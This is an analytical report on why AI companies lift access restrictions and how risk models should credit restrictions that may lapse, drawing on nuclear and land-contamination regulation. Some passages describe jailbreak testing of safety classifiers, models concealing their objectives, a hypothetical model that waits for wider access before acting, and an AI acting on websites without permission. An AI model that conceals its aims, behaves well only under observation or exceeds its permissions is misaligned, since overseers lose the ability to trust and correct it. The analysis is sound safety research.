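OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives a clear example of learning. When OpenAI first offered GPT-3, it capped the length of the model's outputs because it feared that propagandists would use the model to write long misleading articles, as people had done by hand in earlier influence campaigns. It then piloted longer outputs with a small number of customers and found that the caps had "little effect on policy violations". It came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

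OpenAI had also misjudged which kinds of misuse would be common. Many of the hundreds of people it had stopped were trying to use GPT-3 for purposes such as advertising dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies. Developers who set limits before seeing any real use can easily target the wrong danger, and they may only be able to find out by relaxing those limits for a few customers.

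The pilot is better evidence than a general statement of confidence because it tested the limit itself. But OpenAI published neither the number of customers nor the violation rates, and a small pilot could miss a rare harm. The pilot also measured violations by users, and the published account does not rule out the possibility that a cap on output matters more for misaligned behaviour by the model. A cap makes the model stop sooner and gives a person a chance to check what it has done.

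Sometimes the same change improves both safety and sales. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow users' intentions as part of its long-term alignment research, and found that developers overwhelmingly preferred them to the original GPT-3. A company that lifts a restriction after such an improvement gains customers, whether or not that was its aim.

### Safeguards in place of limits

The public release of Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best-documented case of a new safeguard replacing an access limit. Anthropic described several tests of the classifiers that redirect suspicious requests to an older model.

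| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, with no attempt to evade the classifiers | Fable 5 made no progress |
| Single harmful requests from an outside partner, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | Fable 5 complied with none |
| An automated attacker with 400 turns, free to restart or rewind when blocked | More resistant than Anthropic's earlier public models, on mostly simple tasks |
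| Outside bug bounty of over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Brief initial test by the UK's AI Security Institute | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |

The bug bounty gives less assurance than it may seem to. Finding nothing in 1,000 hours rules out, at 95% confidence, only discovery rates above about three per 1,000 hours. At a rate just below that, equally skilled attackers who spent 100,000 hours on the public model would succeed nearly 300 times. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aimed to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it could detect them before they were widely used. Amazon's researchers found a narrower way past the classifiers within days of the launch.

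Anthropic also wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if its safeguards were too broad. Better safeguards and a wish for speed therefore both contributed to lifting the access limit. The tests show that Anthropic had a real replacement for the limit, but not how much longer it would have waited if it had been in no hurry.

The classifiers replace only part of what the access limit did, because they would not normally react if Fable 5 deleted a customer's files during an ordinary programming job.

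### Similar models and spare capacity

The argument that people can get a similar model elsewhere depends on how similar that model is. In mid-2026 a cybersecurity firm said that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, matched Mythos. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, judged that GLM-5.2 and other public models could find many of the same software flaws as Mythos. Mythos stood out because it could combine flaws into a working attack and carry it out unaided, and there was no sign that GLM-5.2 could do this. Kahn expected some open model to do so within months.

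If such a model appears, restricting Mythos will do less to stop attackers, who can use the other model. Copies of GPT-2 raised the same problem in 2019, though OpenAI also had other reasons to release the full model by then. The restriction would still limit misaligned behaviour by Mythos itself, since each additional model in wide use can make its own mistakes.

Capacity is easier to identify as a cause when a company names it beforehand. Anthropic said it would restore Fable 5 as a standard part of subscriptions when it had enough computing capacity. Capacity limits can end suddenly. Kahn relays a report, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI engineers had more than halved the cost of running its models. A saving of that size would let a company double its customers' use without buying more chips, but it would not make the model safer.

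Capacity may also have affected the Mythos access limit. Anthropic cut the price by more than half when it released Fable 5, which may mean the new model was cheaper to run. Anthropic gave only safety reasons for the original limit, so the role of capacity is a guess.

### Limits that companies or governments want to keep

Some limits help a company's business. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic says it wants to prevent developers in authoritarian countries from copying dangerous abilities without the safeguards. It would have reason to block distillation even if copying were harmless, because it loses customers to copies. Competition should therefore make this limit last longer. Some limits on volume may also last longer, since OpenAI found in 2022 that rate limits meant to stop spam also helped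 customers control their spending.

Limits of this kind deserve little credit for reducing misaligned behaviour, however long they last. A ban on copying still lets ordinary customers give the model as much work as they like. By contrast, business customers disliked Anthropic's requirement to keep their data for 30 days, which it introduced with Fable 5 to detect misuse. Within three months, Anthropic had introduced a system designed to monitor use without storing their data.

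Governments can impose or prolong limits that a company would rather lift. Kahn describes US policy in mid-2026 as a de facto licensing system, with officials apparently improvising the rules. The June 2026 directive stopped sales of Fable 5 against Anthropic's commercial interest, and Kahn suggests that Anthropic might have avoided it by handling its political communications differently. How long such a limit lasts depends partly on the company's relations with the officials involved. Clear standards would make its duration easier to predict.

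### Which cases have a known cause

A company's stated reason for lifting a restriction is evidence of why it did so, but companies have an interest in citing safety. The reason is more convincing when the company named the condition for lifting the restriction before it was met, when it published a test whose result could have counted against doing so, or when the reason reflects badly on the company.

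| Change | Best-supported cause | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI relaxes its view of output-length caps | Learning from a pilot | Size of the pilot and violation rates |
| Anthropic drops its general commitment to pause | Competition, by its own account | Whether it would ever have paused |
| Fable 5 returns after its suspension | Government decision | How much the new filter mattered |
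| GPT-5.6 preview ends | Plan announced at the start | Whether bad results would have delayed it |
| OpenAI ends the GPT-3 waiting list | Better safeguards, by its own account | Whether a wish for growth hastened it |
| OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 | Mixed: study results and copies by others | Which reason was decisive |
| Anthropic opens a Mythos-class model to the public | Mixed: classifiers and a wish for speed | How long it would otherwise have waited |
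| Anthropic narrows Fable 5's filters | Mixed: complaints and false alarms | How many justified interventions it lost |

The first four causes are reasonably clear. The explanation for GPT-3 relies on OpenAI's own account, and the last three cases each had several causes. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked, so the early end of that limit is not evidence of the developer's motive.

Commercial pressure probably played some part in most of the voluntary cases, since every company in the table wanted customers. But a motive they all shared can't explain why one limit lasted two months and another 17, or why Anthropic narrowed its filters in the same week that OpenAI announced a new limit. To test the effect of commercial pressure properly, a researcher would need to compare limits that cost a company many sales with similar ones that cost few, and see which ended sooner.

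### Why the cause matters to a risk model

The reason a company lifts a restriction helps determine how dangerous the model is likely to be at that point. If companies lift limits only after good evidence of safety, exposure rises when the hazard rate is low, and the lapse does little harm. If they lift limits because a model has become too valuable to hold back, exposure may rise just as the model becomes capable of more serious mistakes. A capacity limit ends for reasons unrelated to the hazard rate. A risk model that uses one average lapse rate for all three cases would not account for these differences.

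Evidence about one danger is less reassuring about another. OpenAI's pilot and Anthropic's classifier tests both dealt mainly with misuse by people, so neither is a good reason to lower the hazard rate for misaligned actions.

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model show restraint when the shared danger is high, which gives some reason for optimism, but they know how high the danger is and real companies may not. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its models had become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If that happens, a company could lift a restriction because its tests look reassuring even though the true hazard rate is rising.

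## Calculating the value of a restriction that may be lifted

A restriction that removes 90% of a model's exposure warrants a 90% credit only while it is in force. To credit it over a period when it might be lifted, an analyst has to estimate, for each date, how likely it is to still be in force and how much harm unrestricted use would cause.

### The formula for effective credit

The calculation uses six symbols.

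| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | Time since the start of the period, in years |
| T | Length of the whole period, in years |
| h(t) | Hazard rate at time t, in expected harmful actions per task |
| E(t) | Exposure at time t if there were no restriction, in tasks per year |
| r | Fraction of exposure that the restriction removes while it is in force |
| S(t) | Persistence, the probability that the restriction is in force at time t |

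Without the restriction, the expected number of harmful actions per year at time t is h(t) × E(t). While the restriction holds, customers can give the model only (1 − r) × E(t) tasks a year. Since the analyst doesn't know whether it will hold, the expected exposure is an average of the two possibilities:

**expected exposure = S(t) × (1 − r)E(t) + (1 − S(t)) × E(t) = E(t) × (1 − rS(t))**

The next step is to multiply this by the hazard rate and add up the results from time 0 to time T, which is what the integral sign means:

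**expected events = ∫ h(t) E(t) (1 − rS(t)) dt**

Without the restriction, the total would be ∫ h(t) E(t) dt. Effective credit is the fraction by which the restriction lowers that total:

**effective credit = r × ∫ h(t) E(t) S(t) dt ÷ ∫ h(t) E(t) dt**

Effective credit is the fraction removed, r, multiplied by the average persistence. The average is weighted by the harm unrestricted use would cause, so a month with ten times as much potential harm counts ten times as much. If the restriction is certain to last, S(t) is always 1 and the effective credit is r. Where approved users do riskier work than everyone else, r should be the fraction of expected harm removed, not the fraction of tasks.

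The hazard rate needs a date because it can change even if the model doesn't. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as the expected size of harm from a system's behaviour, and argue that it depends on deployment conditions as well as the model. The same system can be riskier with different users or in a different setting. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) likewise recommends updatable estimates of expected harm that depend on both a model's capability and its release conditions.

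*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) scores a model by multiplying its training compute by its autonomy and its reach, meaning the share of users and systems it could affect. A coordinator would recalculate the score whenever the reach changed. This keeps the current score up to date, but a forecast for the coming year still needs S(t) to account for changes that haven't happened yet. Mehta also measures reach relative to the most widely deployed model, so a model's score could fall because another model had spread, even if its own exposure hadn't changed.

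### A 90% restriction over three years

Suppose a restriction removes 90% of exposure and has a median life of one year. If its hazard rate (the chance that it lapses in a given month, if it has lasted until then) is constant, the probability that it is still in force after t years is S(t) = 2^−t, which averages 0.42 over three years. If exposure is also constant, the effective credit over those three years is 0.9 × 0.42, or about 0.38.

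Without the restriction, a model that handles 50 million tasks a month and takes one harmful action per million tasks would be expected to take 1,800 harmful actions in three years. An analyst who applied the full 90% credit would forecast 180. Allowing for the chance that the restriction will lapse raises the forecast to about 1,120.

If exposure doubles every year, the effective credit falls further, to about 0.27. The table shows why.

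| Year | Average persistence | Share of exposure if constant | Share of exposure if it doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.72 | 33% | 14% |
| Second | 0.36 | 33% | 29% |
| Third | 0.18 | 33% | 57% |

With doubling, more than half of all the use that the restriction could prevent falls in the third year, when there is on average only an 18% chance that it is still in force. The first year, when the restriction is most reliable, contains only a seventh of the exposure. (Multiplying the yearly figures in the table gives 0.28. The exact result is slightly lower because exposure also grows within each year.)

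The length of the period matters even more than growth. The next table gives the effective credit for the same restriction over three periods. Its last column uses 4.8-fold yearly growth, the rate for traffic through OpenAI's API between 2023 and 2025.

| Period | Constant exposure | Doubling yearly | Growing 4.8-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| One year | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
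| Three years | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

An analyst can ignore both lapse and growth over one month with little error, but doing so over three years would overstate the credit more than fourfold in the last column.

Making a restriction stricter does little to fix this. With constant exposure, increasing r from 0.9 to 1 (no use at all while the restriction holds) raises the three-year credit only from 0.38 to 0.42. Keeping r at 0.9 and extending the median life from one year to three raises it from 0.38 to 0.65.

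A fixed cap isn't much better. If the developer limits use to 5 million tasks a month while demand starts at 50 million and doubles every year, the cap removes 90% of exposure at the start and nearly 99% after three years. But the effective credit rises only from 0.27 to 0.28, because the developer will probably have lifted the cap by then.

Changes in the hazard rate affect the weights as changes in exposure do. If exposure and the hazard rate both double every year, the three-year credit falls to 0.20. If the hazard rate halves every year while exposure doubles, the two cancel out and the credit returns to 0.38. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which danger rises steeply with capability. Without any safety research, the final model's monthly risk of catastrophe is about 57 times a regulator's limit. The scenario rests on other people's judgments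 about future AI, so the number is only illustrative.

### Estimating the lapse rate

The one-year median in these examples is an assumption. To estimate a lapse rate from past cases, an analyst can divide the number of lapses by the total time for which restrictions were under observation:

**lapse rate = number of lapses ÷ total time observed**

A restriction that is still in force (a censored case) adds to the time observed but not to the number of lapses. For example, if the limit on Anthropic's Mythos models counts as still in force, it adds 242 days and no lapse. Leaving it out would raise the estimated rate from 1.8 to 2.2 lapses a year.

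The table applies the formula to the seven access limits in the case histories. The median life is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the lapse rate.

| Cases and how Mythos is counted | Lapses | Days observed | Lapse rate per year | Median life | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, Mythos lifted on day 63 | 7 | 1,071 | 2.4 | 106 days | 57–264 days |
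| All seven, Mythos replaced on day 63 | 6 | 1,071 | 2.0 | 124 days | 64–337 days |
| All seven, Mythos still in force | 6 | 1,250 | 1.8 | 144 days | 74–393 days |
| Only limits set and lifted by choice, Mythos lifted | 4 | 1,027 | 1.4 | 178 days | 81–653 days |

The intervals are wide because the estimate's precision depends on the number of lapses, and there are at most seven. In the first row, the top of the interval is more than four times the bottom. Leaving out the leak and the two government interventions, as in the last row, raises the median by two thirds. The intervals are still too narrow, because they assume independent cases from a random sample, which these are not.

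For misaligned behaviour, the first row is the most relevant, because the public has had the same underlying model as Mythos 5 since June. At 2.4 lapses a year, a restriction that removes 90% of constant exposure has an effective credit of 0.34 over one year (interval 0.20 to 0.58). The one-year median in the worked example lies outside the interval in the first row, so it was generous for a typical access limit.

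A single restriction provides very little evidence about the lapse rate. If a restriction has held for 242 days, we can rule out only median lifetimes shorter than about 56 days, at 95% confidence.

The formula also assumes that the lapse rate is constant, but the seven cases fit that assumption poorly. At a constant 2.4 lapses a year, about one limit in eight would last less than 20 days, but three of the seven did. The sample probably mixes short interventions with limits that companies meant to keep for months.

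When a developer has announced an end date, the analyst should use that date instead of an average rate. If a company says it will open a model after 30 days and usually keeps to its schedules, S(t) stays close to 1 for 30 days and then drops to almost 0. Over a year of constant exposure, the credit for such a 90% restriction is about 0.07. The government examinations of up to 30 days under the US executive order would therefore lower an annual risk estimate very little.

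### When the lapse rate is uncertain

An analyst who isn't sure of the lapse rate should calculate persistence at each possible rate and then average the results. Averaging the rates first underestimates persistence at long durations. Suppose some restrictions are durable and others flimsy, and nobody can tell them apart at the start. The flimsy ones soon lapse, so the restrictions that remain after several years are mostly durable. Persistence therefore falls quickly at first and slowly later, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail.

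*Nonparametric Bayesian Lomax delegate racing for survival analysis with competing risks* (2018) sets out a convenient version. If the possible lapse rates follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative, persistence is:

**S(t) = (1 + t/b)^−a**

Here a and b are the parameters of the gamma distribution. The average lapse rate is a/b, and a larger a means less uncertainty about it. The lapse rate for restrictions that have already lasted t years is a/(b + t), which falls as t rises.

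The table compares a known lapse rate with an uncertain one, with a = 1 and b = 1 year so that the restriction has a median life of one year in both cases.

| Time | Still in force, known rate | Still in force, uncertain rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 50% |
| 3 years | 12.5% | 25% |
| 5 years | 3.1% | 16.7% |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 9.1% |

If the rate at which restrictions are lifted is known, a restriction that has lasted three years has a 50% chance of surviving another year, the same as on its first day. If the rate is uncertain, the chance is 80%, because lasting three years is evidence that the restriction is a durable one. The same curve appears in research on animal behaviour. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* credits Sozou with deriving it for rewards that may disappear at an unknown rate, such as stored food that other animals might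 raid.

The heavy tail raises the three-year credit from 0.38 to 0.42 with constant exposure, and from 0.27 to 0.33 if exposure doubles yearly. The increase is larger if the analyst holds the average rate fixed instead of the median. With the average at 0.69 lapses a year, uncertainty raises the constant-exposure credit to 0.49. An analyst could therefore raise the credit merely by claiming more uncertainty about the lapse rate. To prevent this, an assessment should state where its range of lapse rates comes from and also report the credit at the high end of that range.

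The case histories imply a thinner tail than the table does. If an analyst starts with almost no opinion about the lapse rate and then learns of seven lapses in 1,071 days, a is 7 and b is 1,071 days. The chance that a restriction lasts a year is then 13%, compared with 9% if the rate were known exactly. The chance that it lasts three years is 0.7%, compared with 0.08%. Uncertainty about the rate makes the three-year chance about nine times as high, but both figures are too small to justify much credit.

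### When lapse and hazard are linked

The formula assumes the hazard rate is unrelated to whether the restriction has lapsed. Companies' reasons for lifting restrictions suggest that the two are often related, and the link can go in either direction.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, the limit holds and exposure is 0.1, and in the other the company has lifted it and exposure is 1. If the company lifts the limit because the model has become more capable and therefore more valuable, the hazard rate may be higher in the second world. Let it be 1 where the limit holds and 4 where the company has lifted it. Expected harm is then:

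**0.5 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 4 × 1 = 2.05**

An analyst who treated hazard and exposure as independent would multiply the average hazard rate, 2.5, by the average exposure, 0.55, and get 1.375, which is a third too low.

If the company lifts the limit only after improving its safeguards, the hazard rate may be lower where the limit has been lifted than where it still holds. If the rate is 0.25 where the limit has been lifted and 1 where it holds, expected harm is 0.175. An analyst who assumed that the hazard rate was independent of whether the limit was lifted would get 0.34, nearly twice as much.

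| Hazard rate if the limit holds | Hazard rate if lifted | Expected harm, assuming independence | True expected harm | Credit, assuming independence | True credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.375 | 2.05 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.175 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The credit columns compare expected harm with the harm unrestricted use would cause in both worlds. Assuming independence gives a credit of 0.45 in both cases, although the restriction is worth four times as much in the second. An analyst who knows only that a restriction has an even chance of lasting therefore can't say much about its value.

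The formula still works if the analyst weights persistence by the hazard rate as well. In the first case, a fifth of the total hazard lies in the world where the limit holds, so the weighted persistence is 0.2 and the credit is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. In the second case, four fifths of the hazard lies there, so the credit is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The credit depends on how likely the restriction is to hold in the situations where the model is most dangerous.

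Banks call the first kind of link wrong-way risk, meaning that a borrower tends to owe the most when it is most likely to default. Nagaraj and Lee found that in their simulation of AI agents, wrong-way risk affected the worst losses far more than the average. Attacks started in only 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the 1% of sessions with the largest losses. The largest loss in a thousand sessions was about 210 times the average. Their parameters are illustrative, but an estimate of expected harm could similarly be only moderately wrong while the estimate of extreme harm was badly wrong.

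Nobody has measured how closely lapse and hazard are linked for real AI models. Until someone does, an analyst could calculate the credit under both assumptions and report the range, which would be 0.18 to 0.72 in the example. The main way to narrow that range would be to argue about why the company is likely to lift the restriction.

### Gradual loosening and reimposed limits

Companies often loosen a restriction in steps, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2 when it admitted people from a waiting list in batches. The analyst can then replace rS(t) in the formula with the fraction of exposure the restriction is expected to remove at each date. If that fraction falls in a straight line from 90% to zero over three years and exposure is constant, the effective credit is 0.45. If exposure doubles yearly, the credit is 0.30, because the average task takes place almost two years in, when the restriction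 removes less than a third of exposure.

A company or government can also reimpose a limit. S(t) then means the probability that the limit is in force at time t, even if it lapsed earlier. Suppose the limit has a median life of one year and, after it lapses, the median wait until it is reimposed is two years. The three-year credit with constant exposure then rises from 0.38 to 0.48. In the long run the limit would be in force a third of the time, so its average credit would level off at 0.30 instead of falling towards zero. If the company has published the model's weights, the chance of reimposing the limit is zero and the original calculation applies.

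This extra credit may be too generous, because a company is most likely to reimpose a limit after something has gone wrong. Anthropic suspended live web access in its internal tests only after Claude had acted on real websites without permission. Such a limit can prevent further incidents but not the one that led to it. If the first incident could be catastrophic, the analyst should give no credit for limits imposed only afterwards.

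### Several limits lifted by one decision

Developers often combine restrictions so that one still helps if another fails, an approach engineers call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI safety needs this approach because no single technique is reliable enough. A second restriction adds less protection if both can lapse together.

Suppose an approved-user list removes 90% of exposure, and a limit on permissions removes 80% of what remains. With both in force, only 2% is left. Each has a median life of one year. If they lapse independently, the expected share of exposure after a year is:

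**(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33**

If the company lifts both in a single decision, there is an even chance that both are still in force and an even chance that both have gone:

**0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.51**

Over three years of constant exposure, the credit for the user list alone is 0.38. Adding the permissions limit raises the credit to 0.54 if the two lapse independently, but only to 0.41 if they lapse together. Most of the apparent benefit of the second limit therefore depends on assuming that they lapse independently.

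Safety engineers call a single event that disables several protections a common-cause failure. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has concluded from operating experience that such failures are a significant reason safety systems become unavailable, because they can defeat redundancy. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe the usual way to estimate them, the beta-factor model, which is part of an international safety standard. The model assigns a fraction, β, of each component's failures to causes that disable all the components at once, and treats the rest as independent.

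Applied to the two limits, β is the fraction of lapses that come from a shared decision.

| Fraction of lapses that are shared (β) | Three-year credit for both limits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.41 |

Publishing a model's weights corresponds to β = 1 for every restriction on it. A general launch may come close, since it can open access, lower the price and add tools on the same day. Limits that different people control for different reasons are more likely to lapse separately. For example, a data-protection rule that a customer's lawyers enforce could remain after the developer drops its user list.

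The same problem arises across companies, because some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. An analyst can still add up the average harm from each company's models to get the total expected harm, but the chance of a very bad year is higher than the separate estimates imply.

### The chance of at least one event

Expected events are a suitable measure for harms that can happen many times, such as deleted files. For a catastrophe, the more useful figure is the probability of at least one. If harmful actions occur independently, and H is their expected number, then:

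**probability of at least one = 1 − e^−H**

Gan uses this formula for an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A 1% risk each month adds up to H = 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. H and the probability are nearly equal when H is small, but they diverge as H grows because H can exceed 1. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development goes ahead at full speed, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

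Nagaraj and Lee use a similar formula for an agent that takes many steps, but they describe the probability of at least one harmful action as rising more than proportionally with the number of steps. It actually rises slightly less than proportionally. At a 1% risk per step, the probability is 11.4% for 12 steps and 21.4% for 24 steps.

When a restriction may be lifted, the analyst must calculate the probability of at least one event separately for each way the restriction might turn out, then average the results. Suppose unrestricted use would cause two expected events over the period. There is an even chance that a restriction that cuts expected events by 90% holds throughout, leaving 0.2, and an even chance that the company lifts it immediately, leaving 2. The probability is 18% in the first case and 86% in the second, so the correct answer is 52%. Averaging the expected events first and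 putting the resulting 1.1 into the formula would give 67%, which is too high.

Without the restriction, the probability of at least one event would be 86%. The restriction's credit is therefore about 40% for that probability and 45% for the expected number of events. The two credits are nearly equal when events are rare.

A restriction can also delay an event without preventing it. An analyst who checks only whether a catastrophe happens within three years will miss the difference between a catastrophe in the first month and one in the last. The difference matters if people could use the extra time to make the model safer.

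### Where the calculation fails

The formula assumes that nobody does the tasks a restriction removes, but customers who can't use one model often use another. If a restriction keeps 45 million tasks a month away from a new model, and customers give them to an older model with half the hazard rate, those tasks still cause 22.5 harmful actions a month. Approved use of the new model causes another five, for a total of 27.5, compared with 50 without the restriction. The credit should therefore be 45%, even while the restriction is fully in force. An assessment of a company or of AI as a whole has to include this displaced harm, although an assessment of a single model can leave it out.

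Limits on customers also don't reduce the developer's own use. Mehta notes that developers often use a model internally before release, that internal versions are often the most capable, and that few rules apply to them. If a company's staff give the model 10 million tasks a month in addition to the customers' 50 million, a restriction that cuts customer use to 5 million reduces the total from 60 million to 15 million. The credit is therefore 75%, rather than the 90% calculated from customer use alone, assuming that staff tasks are no riskier than customers' tasks. Mehta suggests setting a minimum value for the reach of any highly capable model, so that a fully isolated one doesn't appear risk-free.

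Some danger may not depend on use. Gan distinguishes state hazard, which accumulates for as long as a model of a given capability exists, from step hazard, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A limit on customers reduces the part of the state hazard that comes from their use, but it doesn't affect step hazard unless the lost revenue also slows the company's research. A risk model should therefore apply the credit only to harm from deployment.

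A restriction can be worth more than the formula gives if it helps make the model safer. In Gan's scenario, a company that put all its computing capacity into safety research would halve the hazard in 2.9 months. If a restriction freed enough capacity to halve the hazard rate by the time it lapsed, the three-year credit in the worked example would rise from 0.38 to 0.67. But Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is, and a company may use the spare capacity for something else. A restriction can also slow learning, since fewer users find fewer faults. An assessment should account for these effects separately and require evidence that the safety research is happening.

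The calculation fails most seriously for a model that waits for wider access before acting. Such a model, whose aims conflict with its developer's, would behave well while its access was limited because acting early would risk discovery for little gain. Its measured hazard rate would be close to zero under the restriction and would jump after the restriction lapsed, so even a long clean record would give false reassurance. Similarly, Nagaraj and Lee warn that a system able to recognise a test may behave differently in deployment. If the model acted as soon as the restriction ended, harm would depend on whether the restriction lapsed at any point in the period. With a median life of one year, the chance of a lapse within three years is 87.5%, so the restriction would lower the probability of harm by only 12.5%, about a third of the 38% that the formula gives. Loosening access in small steps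 might not reveal the danger either, since the model could keep waiting until the last step.

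## How other fields credit protections that may lapse

The formula for effective credit requires an estimate of how long a restriction will last, and a handful of cases is too few to estimate this precisely. Regulators of nuclear waste, contaminated land and banks have the same problem with their own protections, and some of their rules don't require such an estimate.

### A nuclear waste repository

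The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico buries US defence waste, contaminated with plutonium and similar elements, in a salt formation. The Department of Energy (DOE) runs the plant, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether it can contain the waste for 10,000 years. One of the worst failures would be someone drilling into the waste while looking for oil or gas, unaware that it was there.

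Regulators call protections that depend on people and governments "institutional controls". Active controls, such as fences, patrols and monitoring, need continuing work, while passive controls, such as stone markers, archived records and limits on land use, need little or no upkeep.

DOE can't count active controls for more than 100 years after it closes the repository (40 CFR 194.41, reproduced in DOE's *Active Institutional Controls*, 2009). Within that limit, EPA (1998) let DOE assume that a fence, warning signs and patrols would prevent all accidental drilling. Members of the public objected that nobody could promise perfect protection for a century. EPA agreed that it couldn't be certain, but replied that DOE could already run such controls and that patrols would probably notice drilling, because it takes extensive resources, legal permission and a long time to set up.

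The rule on passive controls (40 CFR 194.43) lets EPA grant credit for several hundred years at most. The credit may decline over time, and DOE may never assume that passive controls remove all chance of intrusion. EPA (1996) said no rigorous method existed for working out how much credit to give, so it expected DOE to ask a panel of experts.

EPA's *CARD No. 43 Passive Institutional Controls* (1998) describes how DOE arrived at the 99% reduction it requested in the likelihood of intrusion from year 100 to year 700. DOE planned a 10-metre-high earth bank, 48 granite monuments with warnings in seven languages, and thousands of small buried markers. It cited Stonehenge and the pyramids to argue that these were virtually certain to last. It also argued that drillers would still understand English. The only plausible failure left, in DOE's view, was a driller with a valid lease who put the well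 in the wrong place. DOE found five such mistakes among 429,000 wells in the surrounding region, a failure rate of about 0.001%, and raised the rate to 1% to be cautious.

EPA refused the credit. It had expected DOE to use an expert process, but DOE used only a review by three people. The rules for expert panels required at least five. EPA also found that DOE had used its assumptions to rule out failures instead of estimating how likely they were. The count of five mistakes relied on anecdotes, because the agencies DOE contacted kept no records of such mistakes. It also left out errors by officials. DOE documents had overlooked or dealt inconsistently with two active leases and a gas well inside the protected area. In 1996 someone drilled a well nearby on a lease that DOE had bought 18 years earlier to prevent drilling.

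An estimate with a thousandfold safety margin was still wrong because it covered only one kind of failure. Counting only the AI restrictions that developers formally lifted would be a similar mistake, because it would leave out the leak of Stable Diffusion's weights and the public release of the model underlying Mythos 5.

The credit would have made little difference over the 10,000 years. If people would otherwise drill at a constant rate, full credit for 100 years and 99% credit for another 600 would remove 6.9% of the expected intrusions, compared with 1% for active controls alone. EPA certified the plant in the same decision that refused the credit, because it wanted safety to depend on the site's physical features.

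EPA allowed DOE to apply again with an expert study, but DOE's *Passive Institutional Controls* (2014) reports that DOE claimed no credit in its 2004 assessment. DOE also postponed work on the controls, moving the planned construction of a test version of the earth bank from 2004–2009 to 2018.

EPA's reasons for accepting full credit at first apply poorly to AI. Drilling a well takes long preparation, but a developer can open a model to the public in a day. Full credit for an initial period would therefore require a firm commitment from the developer to keep the limit in place, not just the ability to do so.

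The expert panel is easier to adapt. EPA wanted it to include archaeologists and people from the oil and gas industry, who know why someone might drill. A panel on AI access limits could likewise include people who have run product launches, since they may know more than safety researchers about the pressures to lift a limit.

EPA's treatment of future drilling would be a poor model for AI. EPA told DOE to use the average drilling rate of the past 100 years and to assume that society would otherwise stay the same, because nobody could predict how it would change. Drilling had been unusually frequent in the past 50 years, so the 100-year average was lower than a 50-year average would have been. An average of past AI use would be far below current use, and even current use would be too low for a forecast covering several years.

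### The failed-control test

One US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule does not require anyone to predict how long a control will last. A company that has used radioactive material can end its licence and leave some contamination behind if restrictions on the land protect the public. *Criteria for license termination under restricted conditions* (eCFR, 10 CFR 20.1403) sets two main tests. The average person in the most exposed group must receive no more than 25 millirem of radiation a year from the site with the restrictions in force, and no more than 100 millirem a year if the restrictions fail.

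The second test limits how much a site can rely on restrictions to reduce the dose people receive. If people would receive 100 millirem without restrictions, the site can rely on restrictions to reduce that by 75%, to 25. A site where people would receive 200 millirem without restrictions fails the test, however effective its restrictions are.

The NRC allows a dose of up to 500 millirem if the restrictions lapse, provided that further cleaning would be technically impossible or prohibitively expensive, or would do more harm than good. The company must then arrange durable controls and pay for a government body or independent third party to check them at least every five years. If it puts the money in a trust, the trust must be outside its control, and the company must assume a return of only 1% a year after inflation. At that rate, upkeep of $100,000 a year requires $10 million.

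The NRC requires low-level waste sites to protect accidental intruders at any time after active controls end, according to CustomsMobile's *Protection of individuals from inadvertent intrusion*. Their design must therefore be safe enough without guards.

An AI version of the failed-control test would set one limit on expected harm with the restriction in force and a higher limit without it. Suppose the limits are 10 and 40 harmful actions a month, which keeps the NRC's ratio of one to four. Suppose also that a model takes one harmful action per million tasks, and handles 5 million tasks a month under the restriction and 50 million without it. The model would pass the first test with five expected harmful actions a month but fail the second with 50. To pass both, the developer would have to reduce the rate to 0.8 harmful actions per million tasks.

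One month of restricted use without a harmful action would show this, since it would rule out rates above about 0.6 per million at 95% confidence. But if demand doubles every year, unrestricted use will reach 400 million tasks a month after three years. The hazard rate could then be at most 0.1 per million, and showing that would take about 30 million tasks without a harmful action, or six months of restricted use. The test should therefore use the highest exposure expected during the period, not the exposure at launch.

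However, a clean record provides little evidence on the second test if approved users do safer work than the public would, or if the model is waiting for wider access before it acts.

Some models will fail the test because the developer restricted them to avoid intolerable harm. Under the NRC's rule, a company can't end its licence on these terms if the site fails both versions of the test, so it remains responsible for the site. A comparable rule for AI could require continued outside supervision of a model that failed, for as long as safety depended on the restriction, instead of banning the model.

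### Hazards that are present only part of the time

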